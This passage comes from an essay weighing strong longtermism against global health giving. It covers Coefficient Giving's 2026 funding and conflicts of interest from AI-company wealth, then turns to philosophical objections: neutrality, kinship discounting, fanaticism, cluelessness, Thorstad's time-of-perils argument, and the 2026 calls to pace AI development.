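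Spending on global health grew quickly too. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised that year's commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, which it called a one-off surge in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). Four months later, Reid (2026) announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that Coefficient Giving had committed another $3.5 billion for those two years, including $2 billion for malaria. The 2026 commitments for AI, biosecurity and GiveWell add up to more than the $2 billion total in the table, so some of the figures must measure different things. One likely reason is that grants lag behind commitments. By the end of November, Coefficient Giving had funded only $373.4 million of the year's GiveWell grants.

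One of those grants will pay for more than 16 million bed nets in Nigeria. A donor who fully trusted Greaves and MacAskill's comparison of bed nets with AI safety would find it hard to justify spending billions on malaria. Coefficient Giving says a staff shortage limits how fast its AI and biosecurity grants can grow, but in that case Greaves and MacAskill would advise saving the money for later. So Moskovitz and Tuna don't appear to be acting on strong longtermism.

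Most of the money that other rich people give on Coefficient Giving's advice evidently isn't for longtermism either. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that outside donors had given more than $300 million over about two years, mostly to global health causes that the organisation recommended, though some of these donors may not be in technology.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the donors have abandoned the poor, but it doesn't address Kemp's objection to billionaires deciding such things at all. Kemp uses GiveWell himself and thinks effective altruism may have done more good than harm. Reid says giving accelerated mainly because Moskovitz and Tuna wanted to spend faster, and a couple who can choose to give billions of dollars to fight malaria can also choose to stop. Crary makes a related complaint that big charities enjoy tax exemptions while answering to almost nobody.

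Donors' own interests may matter more from now on, because much of the new money will come from AI companies. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Smith cites an estimate that Anthropic's and OpenAI's stock market listings could create $370 billion in charitable assets. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily invested in AI. Even a malaria charity has a stake, since Coefficient Giving has promised the Against Malaria Foundation future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments.

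This is a sharper conflict of interest than the one with FTX. Bankman-Fried's fortune came from cryptocurrency, which longtermists mostly didn't study, whereas AI safety researchers may come to depend for funding on the share prices of the companies they are supposed to check. If they persuaded governments to halt development of the most advanced AI, much of that funding could disappear. Kemp's thought experiment could then become a practical test of whether people with AI fortunes will fund campaigns to stop their own companies.

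### Whether donor support counts against the argument

Crary says that money doesn't reliably indicate good ideas, but it doesn't reliably indicate bad ones either. Musk's opinion of the calculation doesn't change how many people might live in the next million years, and a reader can check the multiplication without knowing who paid for it.

But Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI risk rest largely on expert opinion, and donors have helped to decide who becomes an expert. Coefficient Giving says it "jumpstarted" the field of AI safety in 2015, and a field that donors helped build probably attracts people who already think the danger is serious. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among people with no connection to the field. Reassuring estimates from AI companies' employees call for the same caution, because their salaries and shares give them a reason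 to be optimistic.

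## The weight of far-future people against present needs

Kelly's other objection is that speculative populations shouldn't outweigh people who are suffering now. This can rest on any one of at least three separate doubts. We might owe nothing to people who may never exist. Even if we do owe them something, a tiny chance of helping a vast number of them may be a poor reason to give up a near-certain smaller benefit. And perhaps nobody can foresee what would help them.

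### Do possible people count?

The MIT philosopher Kieran Setiya reviewed MacAskill's book in *The New Moral Mathematics* (Boston Review, 2022). He describes a choice between saving a million lives today and cutting the probability of early extinction by one in a million. If avoiding early extinction would let 8 trillion more people live, the cut saves 8 million lives in expectation, so a utilitarian should let the million die. Setiya grants that effective altruists needn't be utilitarians and that they respect people's rights. But he thinks they still make this calculation when deciding how to help others, and it includes people who would otherwise never exist.

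He defends the intuition of neutrality, the view that creating an extra happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. If that is right, he concludes in a passage Steele quotes in *neutrality and longtermism*, "the longtermist's mathematics rest on a mistake". He still thinks we may be doing far too little about pandemics and nuclear war, but his concern is for people who will exist.

MacAskill argues against neutrality with the case of a woman who can conceive now and have a child who will suffer migraines, or wait and have a child who won't. If having either child is exactly as good as having none, the two outcomes are equally good and she has no reason to wait, which is clearly wrong. Wolfendale (2022), in *practical reasoning*, called this a "truly, characteristically bad argument". Setiya objects that neutrality needn't mean exact equality. Being a philosopher may be neither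 better nor worse than being a poet, yet a well-paid philosopher is better off than a badly paid one.

Melinda Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, repairs neutrality differently, by restricting when adding people leaves the world exactly as good. One restriction is that no other available outcome would be better for those same people. This addresses the case of a child whose migraines her parents could have prevented, but it is less clear that it addresses that of a mother who waits and has a different child.

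Richard Chappell, a philosopher who defends utilitarianism, thinks Setiya ignores the problems with neutrality. In *Puzzles for Everyone*, he points out that neutrality makes a future utopia no better than a lifeless rock. It also implies that a good enough party for people already alive could make up for there being no later generations. He suggests that anyone who finds this tolerable should imagine Cleopatra making the decision. Setiya rejects the total view because it leads to the repugnant conclusion that a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller flourishing one. Chappell replies that neutrality doesn't rank the flourishing population higher either, since it treats the two as on a par.

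These are serious problems, but Setiya can avoid some of them by valuing the future for reasons other than the number of lives in it. Long Now Boston published his suggestion that we should care about "the continuation of the human story". *Eigenism* (2026) similarly treats future people as a continuation of our own pattern, and opposes Greaves and MacAskill's 2019 remark that short-run effects are "little more than tie-breakers". On either view extinction would be terrible, but a future with a thousand times as many people needn't be a thousand times as important. Kelly's objection requires only that we reject this multiplication.

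The dispute remains open. Elliott Thornley argues in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* that views which permit but never require us to create happy people go wrong when we make two such choices in sequence. He thinks governments should do more to prevent extinction.

### Caring more about nearer generations

A critic could instead accept that future people count but give them less weight. In *The only ethical argument for positive δ*, Mogensen (2022) defends a version of this view, which he calls discounting for kinship. He cares more about his wife than about other people without thinking others have a lower moral status. Parents may likewise favour their children, and to a lesser degree their grandchildren, so the living may care less about each later generation as the family tie weakens.

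The weight can't keep falling, though, because we owe some concern even to strangers. It would be odd to count a distant descendant for less than an unrelated person alive today. A constant discount rate of 1.5% a year would reduce a person's weight to 1/1,710 after 500 years and to about 1/3,000,000 after 1,000. Mogensen finds even the first reduction excessive and suggests that the weight should never drop below 1/500.

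If we apply that minimum to all 10^14 future people in Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, their figure for AI safety falls from 100 lives per $100 to 0.2, still eight times the figure for bed nets. Mogensen accepts that large future populations could still dominate our decisions.

Kinship is also an awkward basis for Kelly's objection. To a donor in London, a child at risk of malaria in Nigeria is a stranger, and so is that child's great-grandchild. Mogensen answers this problem by asking what humanity as a whole should do, since everyone born later will descend from somebody alive now. This approach makes sense for a climate treaty, but it's harder to see why a private donor should reason on behalf of the species.

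### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

Greaves and MacAskill ask us to choose between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves

10^18 × 10^-12 = 10^6

people in expectation, a thousand times as many. It will also almost certainly save nobody, and the thousand will die for nothing. To accept gambles like this is fanaticism, and Greaves and MacAskill call the problem one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail.

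They reply, in part, that avoiding fanaticism has consequences that are hard to accept. They cite work by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, who start with a certain benefit, then reduce its probability very slightly while making the prize much larger. That looks like an improvement. But if we repeat the step often enough, and each gamble is better than the one before, we end up preferring an almost hopeless gamble to the certain benefit. To avoid this, we must either say that at some step no increase in the prize, however large, could make up for a minute loss of probability, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

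Chappell rightly says that every moral theory faces this problem, including those of utilitarianism's critics. But it doesn't follow that we should accept the gamble. Someone may reasonably find it less bad to ignore one-in-a-trillion chances than to accept it, even without a neat rule for where to start ignoring them.

Greaves and MacAskill also argue that the relevant probabilities aren't that small. Cyclists wear helmets on rides with a one-in-a-million risk of death, and the estimated reduction in risk from spending $1 billion on AI safety is ten times as large, at one in 100,000. This is a good answer for a society if the estimate is roughly right. But for one donor giving $10,000, the reduction is only one in ten billion, and they concede that people base few ordinary decisions on odds that small.

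Estimates of the number of future people also depend on small probabilities. If humans have a 0.01% chance of filling the Milky Way, that alone adds at least 10^32 people to the expected total. Even the "low" estimate of 10^18 needs only a one-in-a-billion credence that humanity settles the solar system. So a critic who distrusts tiny probabilities has good grounds to reject both larger estimates and argue only about the restricted one.

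### Can anyone foresee the effects?

Cluelessness about an act's distant effects is a different problem from low odds. A trip to the shops can change who meets whom and therefore who is born centuries later. Greaves and MacAskill think we can ignore such effects because they are as likely to be good as bad. They say AI safety research is different because the researchers have a definite aim, and it would be too pessimistic to think they are as likely to do harm as good.

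Greaves and MacAskill then consider a harder case, a longtermist in the Middle Ages who would probably have known nothing about the value of speeding up the scientific revolution and might have paid to spread Christianity by force. We may be missing something equally important. They answer that we can include "everything I haven't thought of" as one of the possibilities and act reasonably on what we know. That may be correct about rationality, but the medieval longtermist could have said the same, and the people attacked with his money would still have suffered.

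Greaves and MacAskill assume that efforts to deflect asteroids and prepare for them would reduce the danger. But the philosopher David Thorstad reports in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that leading researchers on existential risk oppose developing deflection technology. People could also use it for mining or weapons, which might make it more likely to send an asteroid towards Earth than away from it. Looking for asteroids still seems harmless, but whether the whole programme raises or lowers the danger depends on who controls the technology.

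One response to this sort of uncertainty is to use a range of probabilities instead of a single number. We then call an option better only if it has the higher expected value across the whole range. If AI safety does less good than bed nets on some estimates in the range, we can't say that AI safety is better. Greaves and MacAskill don't think any reasonable range includes estimates that low, but they are more confident that a single estimate shouldn't be that low.

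The objection that we can't predict an action's distant effects applies to present-day aid as well as to longtermism. Saving a child from malaria also has effects that last for centuries, which Greaves and MacAskill leave out of their comparison. If unknown effects should stop us acting, they should also stop us distributing bed nets. The better objection is that we should ignore the distant effects we can't predict in either case and compare what remains. That leaves good evidence of lives saved for bed nets, and an estimate that experts still dispute for AI safety.

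### A future that stays dangerous

Even when he accepts expected value and the total view for the sake of argument, Thorstad doubts that preventing extinction has astronomical value, because many longtermists think the risk of extinction is very high. If they are right, the future they want to protect can also be expected to be shorter.

Suppose each century is worth *v* if humanity survives it, and the risk of extinction is 20% a century for ever. The expected value of the future is

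0.8*v* + 0.64*v* + 0.512*v* + … = 4*v*.

If we removed this century's risk completely, the total would become *v* + 0.8*v* + 0.64*v* + … = 5*v*. Even this enormous achievement would add only *v*, the value of one century, because humanity would then face the same 20% risk again.

The result changes if later centuries are much safer. If the risk falls to 0.1% per century after this one, humanity can expect another 999*v* if it survives this century. Without our help the future is worth 0.8 × (*v* + 999*v*) = 800*v*, and with it 1,000*v*, so the same act now adds 200*v*.

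Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, and both of its parts matter. The danger must end soon, and the risk must then be very low. His figures for removing a tenth of this century's risk, starting from 20%, are:

| Risk per century after the danger ends | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
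| 0.01% | 160*v* | 26.9*v* | 0.1*v* |

He thinks the usual reasons for expecting safety are weak. Humanity may grow wiser, but nobody has explained how this would cut the risk by a factor of hundreds. Richer societies may spend more on safety, but new technology creates most of the danger, and countries tend to leave global problems to one another. Colonies on Mars would help against asteroids but probably not against a hostile superintelligence.

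Thorstad leaves out the possibility that advanced AI ends the danger, for example by giving one authority the means to control every other risk. This is a big omission, since many people who fear AI also expect it to transform everything else if it goes well. A longtermist can also reply that we don't need to be certain that risk will fall. If there is only a 10% chance that it falls to 0.1% next century, and it otherwise stays at 20%, removing this century's risk is worth about 21*v*. If there is a 1% chance that it falls to one in a million, removing this century's risk is worth about 2,000*v*. But nearly all of the value then comes from an unlikely and extremely safe future, so the problem of fanaticism returns.

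Thorstad's argument weakens the case for AI safety less than it weakens the claim that the far future dominates everything. If there are ten billion people per century and a permanent 20% risk of extinction each century, Greaves and MacAskill's cautious AI figures give 0.05 lives per $100, only twice the figure for bed nets. Using the surveyed median of 5% for AI risk instead gives 2.5 lives, a hundred times the figure for bed nets.

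### Where the priorities overlap

Stronger health systems would help against both an engineered plague and ordinary outbreaks, so the needs of present and future people overlap, though how much depends on the programme. Greaves and MacAskill use an estimate that spending $250 billion on health systems would remove 1% of a one-in-22,000 risk of an extinction-level pandemic. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, that would save about 3,600 lives in expectation. Bed nets, at $4,000 per life saved, would save 62.5 million for the same money, if anyone could spend so much on them that efficiently. The $250 billion is a deliberately high estimate of the cost, but the case for health spending based on people now alive still has to depend mostly on the benefits in smaller pandemics and everyday medicine.

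The two priorities can lead to different choices about catastrophes that leave survivors. Belshaw's *Population ethics* reproduces a passage in which Setiya is alarmed that MacAskill is so calm about a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, on the grounds that society would probably recover. For people alive today, the difference between that war and extinction is about 80 million deaths out of eight billion, but on the total view it could be trillions of lives. Both sides want to prevent the war, but only longtermists have much reason to put bunkers for a few survivors ahead of hospitals.

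The 2026 calls to slow AI development are a better example of overlap. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for slowing improvements in AI models so that safety work could keep up. He lists loss of control, bioterrorism, cyberattacks and economic disruption among the dangers. He also thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. All of these harms and benefits affect people alive now, so his argument can be judged without counting future people.

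Counting far-future people would still affect how long to wait. Suppose 20 million people die because a year's delay makes cures arrive later. If only living people count, the delay must cut the chance of everyone dying by 0.25 percentage points to make up for those deaths. If 10^14 future lives also count, a cut of 0.00002 percentage points is enough. Someone who cares only about living people could therefore support a short slowdown but oppose a longer one that a strong longtermist would accept.

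Both calculations depend on AI being dangerous. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges leading arguments for that danger and points out that such doubts make work on poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive. Those doubts would also weaken the case for AI safety that is based on people alive today.

Despite this overlap, a donor with $4,000 still has to choose. If she buys bed nets, she can expect to save about one life. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures, giving to AI safety does less good than that for people alive today, but far more once future people are counted. Mogensen (2021) argues in *Moral demands and the far future* that utilitarianism seems to put duties to the far future ahead of duties to people who are badly off today. A donor who shares Setiya's view of possible people, or who doesn't trust the figures for AI safety,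 can reasonably buy the nets.
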